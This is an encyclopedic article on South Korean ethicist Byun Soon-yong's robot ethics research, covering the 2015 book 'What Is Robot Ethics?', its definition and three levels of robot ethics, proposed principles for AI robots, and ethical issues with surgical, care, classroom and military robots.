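# Byun Soon-yong's research on robot ethics and the book "What Is Robot Ethics?"

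## The book and its definition of robot ethics

Byun Soon-yong (변순용, "Byun, Sun-Yong" in journal records) is a South Korean ethicist at Seoul National University of Education who wrote in Korean on robot ethics through the 2010s. Robot ethics covers ethical questions about making, using and living with robots, such as whether a robot may carry a weapon or who is responsible when a driverless car hits someone. In 2015 Byun and Song Seon-young (송선영), of the ethics education department at Gyeongsang National University, published *로봇윤리란 무엇인가* (What Is Robot Ethics?). The question in the title had no single answer, because some writers used "robot ethics" to mean a branch of philosophy, others the professional duties of engineers, and others a set of rules for the machines themselves.

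Eomunhaksa (어문학사) published the 218-page book in April 2015, according to the repository of Song's university. The repository's entry for *로봇윤리란 무엇인가* (2015) names only Song, presumably because the university catalogues its own staff. Ji Hyun-ah (2020) cites the book under both names, Byun's first, in *로봇윤리(roboethics)의 도덕교육적 적용 방안 연구*, a doctoral thesis at Seoul National University on bringing robot ethics into moral education. The repository entry does not list the chapters, but Ji's page references show that the book defines robot ethics on page 17 and classifies its kinds through page 18, within the first tenth of the book.

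Ji lists an earlier work by Byun and colleagues, from 2014, on the need to teach robot ethics as part of engineering ethics. *Ethical Issues in Surgical Robots* (Song and Byun, 2016) followed a year after the book. The book also came out a year before the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, a match that, by Ji's account, increased interest in what Koreans call the fourth industrial revolution. Byun's term "AI robot" (인공지능로봇), which combines robots and artificial intelligence, dates from 2018.

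### Asimov, Sanremo and the Korean charter

The oldest rules for robots are the three laws in Isaac Asimov's 1942 story "Runaround", which *The EURON Roboethics Roadmap* (Veruggio, 2006) reprints. The first law says that a robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, allow one to come to harm. The second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. The third requires it to protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with the first two. Asimov later added a "zeroth" law that extends the first from individual humans to humanity as a whole.

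All of these laws bind the robot. None of them binds the person who builds, sells or switches on the robot, and they presuppose a machine able to recognise harm and to rank its duties. Ji calls this "futuristic" robot ethics for that reason and sets it against a later, "realistic" kind that starts from the robots people can actually build. (Byun has criticised the laws too.)

Gianmarco Veruggio, an Italian roboticist at the School of Robotics in Genoa, coined the word "roboethics" in 2002 and officially proposed it at the First International Symposium on Roboethics, held in Sanremo in January and February 2004. He chaired the meeting, which brought together roboticists and humanities scholars to found a new branch of applied ethics. Veruggio and Operto (2010) recall in *Ethical and societal guidelines for Robotics* that until then the word had not appeared in any encyclopedia or on Google.

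The roadmap followed two years later. It surveyed the ethical problems robotics would raise over about the next ten years, with more than fifty contributors and funding from EURON, the European Robotics Research Network. Veruggio explains that the contributors barely touched on consciousness, free will or dignity in robots because they judged it premature to deal with them. They instead examined "the human ethics of the robots' designers, manufacturers and users", since military robots and implants in the human body already seemed urgent. Veruggio left open whether Asimov's three laws could ever become the ethics of robots.

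South Korea joined in early, when its industry ministry (산업자원부) drafted a robot ethics charter in 2007. Ji describes this as the first attempt by any government to enact one. Ji also notes that the draft covered users as well as engineers, and contrasts it with the European roadmap on this point, although Veruggio's own text also includes users. A National Geographic article about the plan, reposted on the Lifeboat Foundation's *Gianmarco Veruggio* page, reported that the government wanted to prevent the human abuse of robots "and vice versa".

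In *model behaviour*, a comment published by the magazine The Engineer, Veruggio welcomed the Korean plan but expected it to take a long time. Veruggio reasoned that a charter ought to contain answers, and people working on roboethics were still trying to identify the real questions. Byun and Song's book came eight years after the draft but belongs to that earlier stage of identifying questions. One question that has to be settled before anyone can write rules for robot ethics is whose conduct the rules should govern.

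### The definition on page 17

Ji's thesis lists five definitions of robot ethics. In the one from page 17 of the book, Byun and Song define the field as research aimed at solving the various problems surrounding the relation between robots and human beings, and they specify in parentheses that these human beings are designers, producers, users and managers. They describe the robot as a means, as something that has an ethical domain, or dimension (윤리적 영역), and as something whose performance of its tasks has features of moral action.

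By using the word "relation", Byun and Song place the ethical problem between people and robots. The editors at Kakao, the Korean internet company, wrote in 2018 that robot ethics consists of rules a robot must keep to serve its original purpose of benefiting people, which gives duties only to the robot. Guglielmo Tamburrini, an Italian philosopher, described it in 2006 as a discipline that identifies and analyses the ethical problems of using robots, now and in future. Byun and Song also want the problem solved, while Tamburrini asks for analysis. Their definition is the only one of the five that lists the people concerned.

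Byun and Song's list adds managers (관리자) to the designers, manufacturers and users in Veruggio's European list. The addition is useful in practice because a hospital that keeps a robot in service did not design or build it, and the person operating it may be a nurse who had no say in buying it. Ji reports that another Korean scholar, Go In-seok (고인석), had already rewritten Asimov's three laws in 2011 as duties of the same four groups, those who design, make, manage and use robots. Ji does not connect Go's list with the book's.

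The three descriptions of the robot also have a close relative. Veruggio had sorted opinion among roboticists and the general public into four views of what a robot is:

| View of the robot in Veruggio's paper | What its holders think | Nearest phrase in Byun and Song's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing but a machine | However sophisticated, it will have no consciousness or free will, and no more autonomy than its designer gave it | The robot as a means |
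| A thing with an ethical dimension | Technology, like language, is part of what sets humans apart from animals, so robots are symbolic devices through which people can also do good | The robot with an ethical domain |
| A moral agent | It can do good or evil, and others can do good or evil to it, whether or not it has a mind | The robot whose tasks have features of moral action |
| A new species | It will surpass human beings in morality as well as in intellect | None |

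Three of the four views reappear in the definition in the same order, so Byun and Song probably borrowed them from Veruggio. This is an inference from the similar wording. Ji cites both texts and puts both definitions in one table, but does not trace Byun and Song's wording to Veruggio's four views. Korean ethicists had connected views of the robot with the definition of robot ethics before the book appeared. *A Study of Fundamental Tasks for the Theoretical Foundation of Roboethics* (2013), a paper in the journal of the Korean Association of Ethics, has a section on the problem of defining robot ethics according to views of the robot. The section's heading appears in the contents list published under the shorter English title *A Study of the Theoretical Foundation of Roboethics*, but the heading does not show whose views the section discusses.

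If Byun and Song did take over the scheme, they replaced a claim about what a robot is (a machine) with one about what people use it for (a means). Someone could accept that a robot has an ethical dimension and still treat it as a means, so the first two descriptions need not exclude each other as rival theories do.

Byun and Song's third description is more cautious than the corresponding view that Veruggio reports, which comes from the philosopher Luciano Floridi. Floridi counts artificial agents as moral agents because they can perform actions "for good or evil", regardless of whether they have free will, mental states or responsibility. He calls this "mind-less morality". Byun and Song attribute the moral features to the carrying out of a task and do not call the robot an agent. Their definition is built around designers, producers, users and managers, so it has no obvious place for the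 new species, a robot that has outgrown all four.

### Three levels of robot ethics

Korean writers use one word, 로봇윤리, for both "roboethics" and "robot ethics". Ji complains that researchers use it without separating the ethics of robots from the ethics of people. The remedy is to split the field into three levels according to who must act ethically, and about what.

The first level, roboethics, is applied ethics: philosophical inquiry into what robots do to human life and how people ought to respond. On the second level, robot ethics in the narrow sense, stands engineering ethics, the duties of those who design, make, sell and use robots. The third, robot's ethics, consists of the rules that the robot itself has to follow, and Asimov's laws belong there. Ji cites pages 17 and 18 of the book for the second and third levels. For the first, Ji cites Veruggio, Tamburrini and the engineer Spyros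 Tzafestas instead. Byun and Song's hand in the scheme is therefore better attested for the two upper levels, although their definition on page 17, with its problems between robots and people, already describes applied ethics of much the same sort. (Ji goes on to regroup the three levels into two.)

The differences are easier to see in a hypothetical case, not taken from the book, in which a care robot in a nursing home breaks an elderly patient's wrist while lifting her out of bed.

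At the level of roboethics, responsibility for acting lies with those who decide what robots are for, including legislators, the directors of the home, and any ethicists they consult. They have to ask whether a home should use a machine to lift frail people at all, and whether the patient agreed to it and could have refused. Lifting damages nurses' backs, so they also have to weigh the benefit to nurses against the broken wrist. They might conclude that the robot should not have been used even though everyone involved did their job properly.

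Engineering ethics concerns how each person did their part, given that the robot is already in the room. The designer should have limited the force of the grip and allowed for brittle bones. The manufacturer should have tested the robot properly and warned the home honestly about which patients it could not safely lift. The home's manager had to keep the sensors in repair and train the staff, and the nurse at the controls had to check the patient's position before starting the lift. The list of four groups in Byun and Song's definition is useful here because it includes managers, and so covers the person who put off the repair.

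On the third level, the duty falls on the robot, and the question is which rule it should have followed. Asimov's first law forbids injury and outranks the nurse's order to lift, so a robot that foresaw the fracture should have refused. But if the patient cries out halfway up, continuing may hurt her wrist further, and stopping may cause her to slip and fall. The first law forbids harm through either action or inaction, but it gives no method for choosing between two harms.

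Ji also includes two rather different things in the third level: a moral code that people write into the robot and norms that a robot would lay down for itself. Other researchers separate these. IRI's *Outreach initiative*, a page from a robotics institute in Barcelona, uses "machine ethics" for the programming of moral codes and "Robot's Ethics" for more speculative matters, such as robots' rights and the possible arrival of strong artificial intelligence.

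For the care robot, the distinction determines who is to blame. If programmers wrote the rule "stop when the patient cries out" and the patient fell because of it, the programmers are at fault and the case falls under engineering ethics. Only a robot that had set its own rule could itself be at fault, and Ji judged in 2020 that no robot could yet do that. Byun and Song's phrase about features of moral action fits the programmed robot well enough, because people can judge its lifting careful or reckless even though it never chose the standard they use.

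## The ethical theory and the rules proposed for AI robots

Dividing robot ethics into three levels shows who has duties, but designers and programmers also need to know what those duties are and which takes priority when two conflict. Byun and various co-authors worked on this in a series of papers up to 2019, moving from general theory to principles for AI robots and then to the logic a programmer might use to build morality into a machine. They began by criticizing Western robot ethics.

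### The complaint about Western robot ethics

The 2013 paper *A Study of Fundamental Tasks for the Theoretical Foundation of Roboethics* appeared in issue 88 of the journal 윤리연구, on pages 1 to 26. The bibliographic records list no author. The paper probably belongs with Byun and Song's work, because its two main themes, the semi-autonomy of robots and responsibility for the future, also appear in their 2015 book.

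According to the abstract, robots have developed unevenly across industries, and researchers in the European Union and the United States have pursued their own interests in robotics case by case. The paper aims to identify the limits of this approach and find a theoretical foundation for the whole field.

The complaint is only partly fair, because Veruggio's European roadmap went through robots field by field but also named thirteen general principles. As Ji lists them, they include human dignity, human rights, informed consent, privacy and responsibility for life on earth. However, the list provides no way to decide what to do when privacy conflicts with a benefit.

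The paper's contents list, under the shorter title *A Study of the Theoretical Foundation of Roboethics*, names three features of the field-by-field approach.

- **Applying one value both positively and negatively.** Safety is a reason to send a robot into a minefield instead of a soldier. It is also a reason to forbid the same robot to fire a gun. People who agree entirely about the value can therefore disagree about the robot.
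- **Appeal to better results.** On this reasoning a driverless car is acceptable if it kills fewer people than human drivers do. The comparison leaves out who bears the remaining deaths and whether they accepted the risk.
- **Generalising from single cases.** A patient can consent to an operation by a surgical robot, so informed consent looks like a good rule for robots in general. But a pedestrian never consents to the car that comes round the corner.

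Two years later Byun and Song went through the main ethical theories in turn. Kim Do-yoon (2020), in *인공지능기술과 인간의 책임 연구*, a master's thesis at Jeju National University on AI and human responsibility, reprints a table from pages 50 and 51 of their book. It sets five theories against four points in a robot's life: design and manufacture, management, feedback from use, and use itself. Every cell holds questions. These are some of those for designers and users:

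| Theory | For designers and makers | For users |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology (duties) | Should they give the robot the status of a moral agent? | Should they treat it as a moral agent within limits? |
| Utilitarianism | Should they make robots that earn a large profit, or robots that add to the happiness of all humanity? | Does repeated use add lastingly to the quality of their happiness? |
| Virtue ethics | Which virtues do they need? | If robots improve their character, is a lifetime of interaction with robots desirable? |
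| Ethics of responsibility | Can they take into account the effects on present and future humanity? | Can user and robot take active responsibility in each exchange? |
| Emotivism (morality as a matter of feeling) | How far should they extend the robot's capacity for emotional communication? | Can they form an identity of their own while exchanging emotions with a robot? |

According to Ji, Byun and Song hoped each theory would yield a few minimal principles that anyone could accept, and that these principles could support public agreement on robot law, design and use. This is a sensible approach for people who will never agree on one theory, but it is less clear whether such minimal principles would be enough to decide anything. For example, all five theories presumably condemn a robot built to torture people, but no theory is needed to reach that conclusion.

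### Semi-autonomy and responsibility for the future

The 2013 paper's contents list includes two tasks to complete before robot ethics can be established: assessing Asimov's laws and dealing with semi-autonomy. The heading on Asimov doesn't give a judgment of the laws, but the abstract of Byun's 2018 paper on AI robots does. Byun wanted a guideline that would play the same role as the three laws, reinterpreted for changed times, so the form of a few ranked rules was worth keeping but the content was not.

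Ji reports that Murphy and colleagues (2009) and Go In-seok (2011) had already objected to Asimov making the robot responsible for safety, which no existing robot could be. Go's revision turns the three laws into duties for people. It also narrows the duty of obedience, so that the robot is to follow a human who has authority to command it, rather than human beings in general as in Asimov's version.

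Semi-autonomy (준자율성) describes a robot that acts by itself within bounds people have set. Ji places it in the middle of a three-level scale taken from the Korean scholar Lee Jung-won (이중원). The lowest level is automaticity, the fixed reaction of a simple organism or an automatic machine. A semi-autonomous robot, like a small child or an ape, judges information from outside and chooses what to do on that basis. Ji puts AlphaGo at this level. The highest level is full autonomy, which belongs to a mature human being who understands meanings and acts from free will.

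Much of the disagreement over robot autonomy comes from two uses of the word. Engineers call a machine autonomous when it carries out a task without human intervention. For Kant, autonomy means giving oneself a moral law and obeying it. A robot vacuum cleaner that navigates a room by itself is autonomous only in the engineers' sense. Ji counts Byun and colleagues (2015) among the scholars who would grant AI robots semi-autonomous status. These scholars also hold that people design, make and use robots as tools, so robots cannot have equal standing with humans at any stage.

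Together, the two claims imply that someone must answer for choices they did not make and may not have foreseen, because a semi-autonomous robot makes choices but cannot bear the blame for them. If the robot were merely automatic, its maker and user would answer for it, as they do for a lawnmower. A fully autonomous robot might answer for itself. Byun and Song include this problem in their table as a question about how far responsibility extends for a robot's limited autonomy.

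The 2013 paper closes by describing robot ethics as an ethics of responsibility for the future, and its English abstract specifies the next generations. Such an ethics concerns the people whom present decisions will affect, whereas responsibility in the everyday sense concerns who caused past damage. This partly supports the complaint about single cases, because people not yet born are not patients, passengers or customers in any case an ethicist could study today. If a country lets robots raise its children, this may change what those children later expect from other people, without any single family standing out as having gone wrong.

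It is harder to say what such an ethics requires of an engineer in daily work, because future people cannot object and forecasts about technology are often wrong. Byun and Song asked whether designers *can* take future humanity into account, which suggests that they saw the difficulty.

### From the charter to the four principles

Byun returned to the subject of rules in 2017, in a paper with Shin Hyun-woo, Jeong Jin-gyu and Kim Hyeong-joo. *A Study on Necessity of The Chart of Robot Ethics and its Contents* ("chart" means charter) appeared in 윤리연구 ten years after the government's draft charter. Ji cites pages 299 to 305 of a 2017 work by Byun and colleagues. Those pages fall within this paper's page range, and the citations give an idea of the reasoning.

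The theory starts with Kant's ethics, arguing that people may treat robots as means to a better life because human beings are autonomous and robots are not. It adds that people should use robots for the good of society or humanity as well as for private advantage, provided that this does not damage individuals' private interests. The common good (공공선) in this sense exists when the interests of the many and of each person are compatible. Ji classifies this idea as utilitarian, but the proviso is not very utilitarian, since a strict utilitarian would accept a loss to one person for a larger gain to others.

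The same two values appear in a bill for a Robot Basic Act, introduced in July 2017. Its sixth article required designers to respect human dignity and design robots that could contribute to the common good of humanity. The bill's more specific duties included not infringing basic rights and not endangering the sustainability of the ecosystem.

Byun alone wrote the next paper, *A Study on the Ethical Guideline for artificial intelligence robots* (2018), whose subtitle refers to four principles of AI robot ethics. Byun began by doubting whether robots and artificial intelligence need separate treatment. Kim Do-yoon reports that Byun's example was the self-driving car, which Byun called a "Carbot". The AI decides and the car carries out the decision, so an ethics for only one of them would be incomplete. Byun therefore proposed a single ethics for the AI robot.

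The paper reviews four existing sets of rules: Asimov's laws with their revisions, the ten laws of the manga artist Tezuka Osamu, the 2010 principles of Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), and Japan's 2016 AI research and development principles. Tezuka created Astro Boy, which writers on robots in culture often pair with Asimov's stories to contrast the robot as friend with the robot as enemy.

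The British principles differ most from Asimov's. Ji gives all five:

1. Robots are tools with many uses, and nobody should design them solely or mainly to kill people, except for national security.
2. Humans, not robots, are the responsible agents, and they must design and operate robots in keeping with the law and basic rights.
3. Robots are products, whose design must ensure safety and security.
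4. Robots are manufactured things, so their makers must not use deception to exploit vulnerable users, and their machine nature should be transparent.
5. It must always be clear who is legally responsible for a robot.

Byun's abstract does not give the wording of the four new principles, but it ranks the values behind them. The basic values, human dignity and the common good of humanity, come first. Within the limits they set, the AI robot has instrumental value as a means to human happiness. The robot's own existence therefore has no independent claim to protection, whereas Asimov's laws included self-preservation, though in last place.

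Byun calls the robot an instrument, much as the EPSRC, the British research council, calls it a tool. Byun takes from Asimov the aim of having a few ranked rules about the robot itself. The abstract shows no particular debt to Tezuka or to the Japanese principles. Byun's guideline defines the role and status of the AI robot, whereas Go and the EPSRC concentrate on standards for the people involved with robots. Ethical responsibilities are supposed to follow from Byun's definition.

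| Rules | What they regulate | Who answers for harm |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov, 1942 | The robot's conduct | The robot, according to the critics |
| EPSRC, 2010 | Design and operation by people | Humans, with legal responsibility always clear |
| Go, 2011 | Conduct of designers, makers, managers and users | Those same people |
| Byun, 2018 | The AI robot's role and status | Whoever the robot's status implies |

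### An order to film a guest

Suppose the owner of a home robot orders it to film a guest secretly. What the robot must do under Asimov's laws depends on the word "injure." In the English text that Robohub's *A round up of robotics and AI ethics* (2018) reproduces, the first law uses "injure" for what the robot does and "harm" for what it lets happen. If "injure" means only bodily injury, filming the guest doesn't break the first law, so the second law requires the robot to obey.

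Under a broader reading, humiliation and loss of privacy count as harm, and the robot must refuse if it predicts either. If the owner keeps the recording private and the guest never learns of it, the robot may well predict no harm. The robot must also obey the guest, but the guest does not know about the camera and so cannot tell it to stop. Go's revision makes the owner answerable as a user but otherwise does little for the guest, because the person with authority over a home robot is normally its owner.

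Byun's ranking gives a quicker answer. Secret filming uses the guest for the owner's purposes without giving the guest a chance to object, which violates the guest's dignity whether or not harm follows. The owner might enjoy the film, but the robot should serve human happiness only within the limits of dignity, so it should refuse. The robot does not need to predict whether the filming will cause harm, which is an advantage over Asimov's laws.

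The answer is less obvious if the guest is a carer whom the owner suspects of hitting the owner's elderly father. The father's dignity is then also at stake, and catching an abusive carer serves the common good. Byun's abstract lists both dignity and the common good without ranking them. The 2017 proviso about private interests does not settle the case either, because there are individuals on both sides. Byun's paper ends with a section on applying, adjusting and specifying the principles, and this case would require doing all three.

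The robot's status as an instrument rules out the robot itself as the responsible party, but does not settle who is responsible. An instrument cannot be guilty, so neither the owner nor the manufacturer can escape responsibility by saying that the robot decided. This was a current issue in 2017 because, as Kim Do-yoon notes, the European Parliament had passed a resolution on giving AI robots the legal status of "electronic persons". A robot with that status might itself have been liable.

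The robot's status, though, does little to settle which human is to blame. If the owner explicitly ordered it to film in secret, the owner is to blame, and so perhaps is a designer who allowed recording without a warning light. If the owner only said "keep an eye on my guest" and the robot chose hidden filming as the best way to do it, much of the blame moves to whoever set the limits on its choices. If the manufacturer's software recorded every visitor without telling the owner, the owner is a victim too. In all three cases the robot is an instrument with the same value and the same rank below human dignity, but a different person is responsible each time.

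The cases differ in who gave the order, who knew about the filming and who could have prevented it. These facts concern people and their roles, which Byun's guideline had made less central. Byun's hope holds on one point, that the robot is not responsible. To establish who is, the guideline needs something like Go's duties for designers, makers, managers and users, or the EPSRC's separate requirement that someone always be legally responsible.

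### Programming a moral agent

A robot that is to refuse an order needs a way to apply a principle to a particular case. Byun worked on this problem as corresponding author of *인공적 도덕 행위자(AMA) 윤리적 프로그래밍을 위한 논리 연구 Ⅰ* (2017), whose first author was Choi Hyun-cheol of Chung-Ang University. Choi, Byun and colleagues looked for a logic for programming artificial moral agents, machines that act on ethical guidelines, and matched ethical theories with forms of inference.

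Kant's ethics corresponds to deduction, reasoning from a general rule to a particular case. A robot might start with the rule that nobody may use a person merely as a means, classify secret filming as such a use, and conclude that it must not film people secretly. Programmers call this a top-down approach. Aristotle's virtue ethics corresponds to induction, reasoning from many cases to a general pattern. A robot using this bottom-up approach would learn from many examples that considerate hosts tell their guests about cameras.

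Choi and colleagues turned to abduction to join the two. Abduction, a form of inference that the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described, starts from a puzzling fact and adopts the explanation that would make sense of it. If the guest hangs a towel over the robot's lens, the likeliest explanation is that the guest does not want to be filmed. The robot can then use that hypothesis to identify which rule applies and which earlier cases are similar. (The filming examples are hypothetical.) They presented abduction as a preliminary conclusion and expected it to provide a basis for three existing kinds of software, which rely on logic, stored cases or several interacting agents.

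The scheme may be too neat. Deduction depends on an accurate description of the action, and an owner can describe secret filming as "checking that everyone is safe". Abduction yields a plausible guess that may be false; for example, the towel may just be drying. None of the three forms of inference determines how confident the robot must be before it disobeys its owner, so somebody still has to decide that.

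Choi and Byun (2019) continued the project in *A Philosophical project of hybrid approach to artificial moral agents*. They traced the top-down approach to the idea that morality reduces to formal reasoning, and the bottom-up approach to the idea that morality emerges from a process. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, two American writers on machine morality, had already proposed a hybrid in which a neural network would acquire something like Aristotle's virtues through training. Choi and Byun thought virtue theory was too limited for this, so they turned to models of how moral thinking works, hoping for a more realistic design.

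A machine can be called both a moral agent and an instrument as long as its morality comes from outside. A robot programmed with Kant's categorical imperative did not give itself that rule, so by Kant's standard it remains a thing that people may use. The 2017 charter paper, as Ji cites it, mentions the view that a robot with self-consciousness and free will could deserve to be treated as an end. Byun's 2018 ranking does not cover such a robot, so anyone who accepted that view would have to change the ranking if one were built.

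## The kinds of robots examined

Byun wrote the four principles for all AI robots, but surgical robots raise different problems from classroom robots. Without a chapter list for Song and Byun's book, Ji's page references are the best guide to the robots it covers, and they place robots in schools near the end. Song and Byun wrote a separate paper on surgical robots, and Song alone wrote about care robots and robots in civic life. There is less evidence of their work on military robots, where they were translators, and on self-driving cars, which Byun used as an example.

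### Surgical robots

In their 2016 paper, Song and Byun define a surgical robot as one that performs all or part of an operation, in place of a doctor or together with one. In the abstract, they name the Da Vinci system, in which the surgeon works at a console and robotic arms operate on the patient. At the time, some 35 Korean hospitals had about 46 surgical robots, and surgeons had performed 24,207 operations with them between 2005 and 2012. Song and Byun expected the number to grow, and cited a forecast that the medical robot market would reach 33 billion dollars in 2018.

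They first argue that although the doctor gives the command, the robot actually operates on the patient's body, so it has the status of a moral agent towards the patient. In the milder English version of the abstract, the robot is a "technological agent" between doctor and patient that has its own role and is more than a simple medical tool.

Part of the difficulty is that Korean has two words for "agent": 행위자, someone or something that acts, and 대리인, someone who acts on another's behalf, as a lawyer does for a client. Song and Byun call the robot a 행위자 because it performs the surgery, and then a moral 대리인, with "moral agent" in brackets. Ji uses 행위자 for a moral agent. Song and Byun therefore move from the claim that the robot does something to the claim that it does so for the surgeon, and then to the claim that it has a moral status.

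Ji notes that engineers call anything that performs a task an agent, so the robot counts as one. But its direct contact with the patient does not show that it has moral status, because a scalpel also touches the patient directly and nobody thinks a scalpel has moral status.

The robot is harder to see as the surgeon's proxy, because a proxy normally has some discretion. An assistant surgeon closing a wound chooses where to put each stitch and can refuse to go on if a swab is still inside. A console robot makes no such choices. Its arms only follow the surgeon's control, so it lacks even the semi-autonomy of AlphaGo.

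Lee Jung-won's view could be used to defend Song and Byun. According to Ji, Lee thinks the moral problems a robot's actions cause for people matter more than the kind of morality it possesses, and a surgical robot can cause serious problems. However, Lee's examples are self-driving cars and military robots that act on their own judgement. If causing harm were enough to make something a moral agent, a contaminated drip would be one too. Baek Jong-hyun, another philosopher whom Ji cites, reserves the term "moral agent" for beings that make rules for their own conduct, which excludes every existing robot.

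A console robot is therefore a tool with a causal role. This view fits Byun's 2018 ranking, which gives the AI robot only instrumental value, better than the 2016 Korean abstract does. Song and Byun's definition also covers a robot that operates in place of a doctor, which could be more than a tool. If the surgeon pressed a button marked "close" and the robot decided how to stitch, it would have the discretion of a proxy. The robot still couldn't take the blame for a bad stitch, but the people who programmed its choices might have to take it.

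### Complications, cost and skill

Song and Byun argue that complications often have several causes, and that a robot can make it less clear who should be held responsible. Their point holds even if the robot is only a tool. Suppose doctors find a hole in a patient's bowel two days after an operation. The surgeon may have moved a robotic arm too far, the arm may have slipped because of a fault, or the hospital may have put off maintenance. The patient's tissue may also have been weak. Without the robot, there would be fewer possibilities to investigate.

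They mention a patient who died of a perforated intestine in 2011, and call the death the first publicised medical accident involving a surgical robot. Their abstract doesn't give the cause of the perforation or any legal outcome, so we can't conclude from it that the robot was at fault. The case still helps explain why the public cared about who is responsible when a robot is involved. A robot could also make responsibility clearer if it recorded every movement of its controls and arms and investigators could see the record.

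In their argument about money, Song and Byun note that robotic surgery cost more than conventional surgery and that Korean health insurance did not yet cover it. Critics accused large hospitals of performing more of it for profit rather than for patients' health. Song and Byun add that society has to absorb the high costs of running and maintaining the robots. They expected a few countries or companies to dominate the technology and the gap between rich and poor to widen.

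Much of this depends on prices and insurance rules, and would apply equally to an expensive drug. Song and Byun expect newer robots to make some operations cheaper, especially with public resources. Their worry that patients will become a means of developing robotic surgery is more fundamental. For example, a hospital that recommended the robot because its surgeons needed practice would wrong the patient even if the operation were free.

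The last concern is that surgeons will lose their skill and become technicians. Song and Byun compare the skilled surgeon to a fighter pilot and the technician to someone who clicks a mouse. They want future doctors to master both the console and the older craft of surgery, and leave the teaching methods for later. Doctors have a good practical reason to learn both, since a surgeon whose robot stops halfway through an operation may have to finish by hand. But training time is limited, and practice at the console leaves less time for other practice. Their abstract contains no measurements of surgeons' skill, so the decline is a prediction.

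### Care robots and companions

The main difficulty with care robots is what patients come to feel about them. Song (2017) examines medical care robots, which nurse patients and take part in emotional and psychological therapy. Song argues that such a robot's empathy with a patient comes from big data, which Song interprets as the stories of human lives, and not from the robot itself. If a patient says that a painful knee kept her awake, the robot can respond suitably because many people have already talked about pain and sleepless nights. Song analyses this empathy through "painism", an approach to ethics centred on pain.

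This explains how a robot can respond appropriately without feeling anything, but it is less clear that the response should be called empathy. Gu Bon-kwon, whom Ji cites, describes such machines as robots that act out emotions. On Gu's account, only the person feels anything. Song could accept most of this, but Song's view also draws attention to whose stories the robot has stored. A robot that relied mainly on stories from talkative patients might misjudge a man who never complains.

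Ji lists several risks that remain even when the robot responds well. Children under five may become strongly attached to a care robot, and old people may forget that it is a machine. Mordini, whom Ji cites, thinks old people may feel humiliated if they later realise this. A robot that feeds people who have difficulty using their hands may take away their choice over how they eat. Ji also describes a child who burst into tears when her mother used her foot to push aside Huggable, a bear-shaped robot from MIT. The child thought her mother had mistreated a friend.

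People can react this way without being mistaken about what the robot can feel, just as they get upset when someone kicks a favourite doll. The attachment becomes a problem if it replaces human company or if someone exploits it, for instance by having the robot recommend products to a lonely patient.

### Robots in the classroom

Byun and colleagues saw the emotional side of robots as an opportunity for schools. Ji cites pages 206 to 209 for their 2015 proposal, almost certainly from the book with Song, the only work by Byun from that year in Ji's bibliography. They expected classroom robots to become more than learning aids, and suggested two uses in moral education. Robots could give pupils with autism or physical disabilities emotional support and help with learning. Ji then describes a more distant possibility, in which robots with humanlike intelligence and social abilities would teach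 pupils the subject and empathise with them.

Ji presents mixed evidence about classroom robots. In one primary school, a language robot told stories, asked and answered questions, and repeated phrases as often as pupils needed. Ji cites the same pages of a 2009 study by Tanaka and a colleague for improvements in learning, enjoyment and concentration, and also for worries that robots are unsafe and could make pupils lazy.

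Teachers had doubts of their own. Serholt and colleagues (2017), in *The case of classroom robots*, asked 77 teachers and trainee teachers about using robots in class. As Ji summarises the results, they had four main worries:

- **Privacy.** A robot that records pupils' behaviour and development collects personal data, which someone could later use for another purpose.
- **Dehumanisation.** Robots have few facial expressions, so pupils who spend time with them may become worse at reading human faces. Pupils may also get used to hitting something that cannot be hurt, and then hit people.
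- **Over-reliance.** A robot gives consistent and accurate answers. Pupils may come to trust it more than the teacher, or even reject the teacher.
- **Responsibility.** If a robot harms a pupil or causes an accident, it is unclear who should answer for it.

These are teachers' expectations rather than measured effects, and they apply differently to the two groups of pupils in the 2015 proposal. A pupil in a wheelchair might use a robot to fetch books or reach a shelf. The robot could cause an accident, but it would hardly affect how the pupil reads faces, and it may leave the pupil more time for classmates. A pupil with autism might use the robot to practise conversation. Its limited and predictable expressions could make practice less stressful, or could teach the pupil to understand robots and not people. The important test is whether the pupil gets on better with people afterwards, which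 success with the robot alone would not show.

Privacy is also a greater problem in this second use. To adapt to a pupil's emotions, a robot has to record signs of distress, and these records are more sensitive than a list of vocabulary mistakes.

Song took a more restrained view of robots in *Civic Ethics and the Implication of Moral Education* (2017), which Ji's bibliography lists under Song's name. Song argues that AI robots act autonomously under certain conditions and increasingly take part in relations between people, so society needs standards for this conditional autonomy and for the algorithms that guide the robots in civic life. Song wants each robot to be a useful tool for solving civic problems in a particular field.

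Schools could connect this with moral development, since deciding what a robot should do in public requires pupils to think about how citizens should treat each other. A class might discuss whether a robot at a town hall should serve people strictly in order of arrival or let a distressed visitor go first. This lesson avoids the most speculative part of the 2015 proposal because it does not require the robot to empathise with anyone.

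### Military robots and self-driving cars

Ji's bibliography lists Byun and Song's 2013 Korean translation of a collection by Rafael Capurro and Michael Nagenborg, evidently *Ethics and Robotics* (2009). The collection includes chapters on the risks of robots in war, arms control for unmanned military vehicles, and human rights in robotic warfare. These chapters express the views of their contributors, not necessarily those of Byun and Song. Ji cites the translation for the point that military robots can threaten citizens' privacy because they carry advanced surveillance technology, including software that monitors communications.

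Ji discusses a familiar dilemma about self-driving cars, which Byun calls "Carbots". A car must either kill two pedestrians or sacrifice the one person inside. A utilitarian would save the pedestrians. Ji reports a survey by Bonnefon and colleagues (2015) in which most people agreed but said they would not buy a car that did this. Manufacturers would then have a commercial reason to protect the passenger rather than the pedestrians, who have no say in which car is sold.

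### Where the type of robot matters

The cases are most alike when a robot malfunctions. A faulty surgical arm, classroom robot or car can injure someone, and in each case the maker, the owner and the user may all blame one another. General rules about safety, maintenance and legal responsibility deal with this fairly well. The cases differ more when the robot works as its makers intended:

| Robot | Who directs it | What can go wrong even if it works properly |
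|---|---|---|
| Surgical | The surgeon, throughout the operation | The hospital recommends it for profit, or surgeons lose their skill |
| Care or companion | Often nobody from moment to moment | The patient mistakes it for a friend |
| Classroom | The teacher, in part | Pupils trust it more than the teacher |
| Military | Depends on the machine | The state watches its own citizens |
| Self-driving car | The software | It protects its passenger at a pedestrian's expense |

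Better engineering would not remove most of the harms in the last column. A more convincing care robot is easier to mistake for a friend, and a more accurate classroom robot gives pupils more reason to prefer it to their teacher. Surgeons and pupils may also both lose an ability that they no longer practise with human beings.

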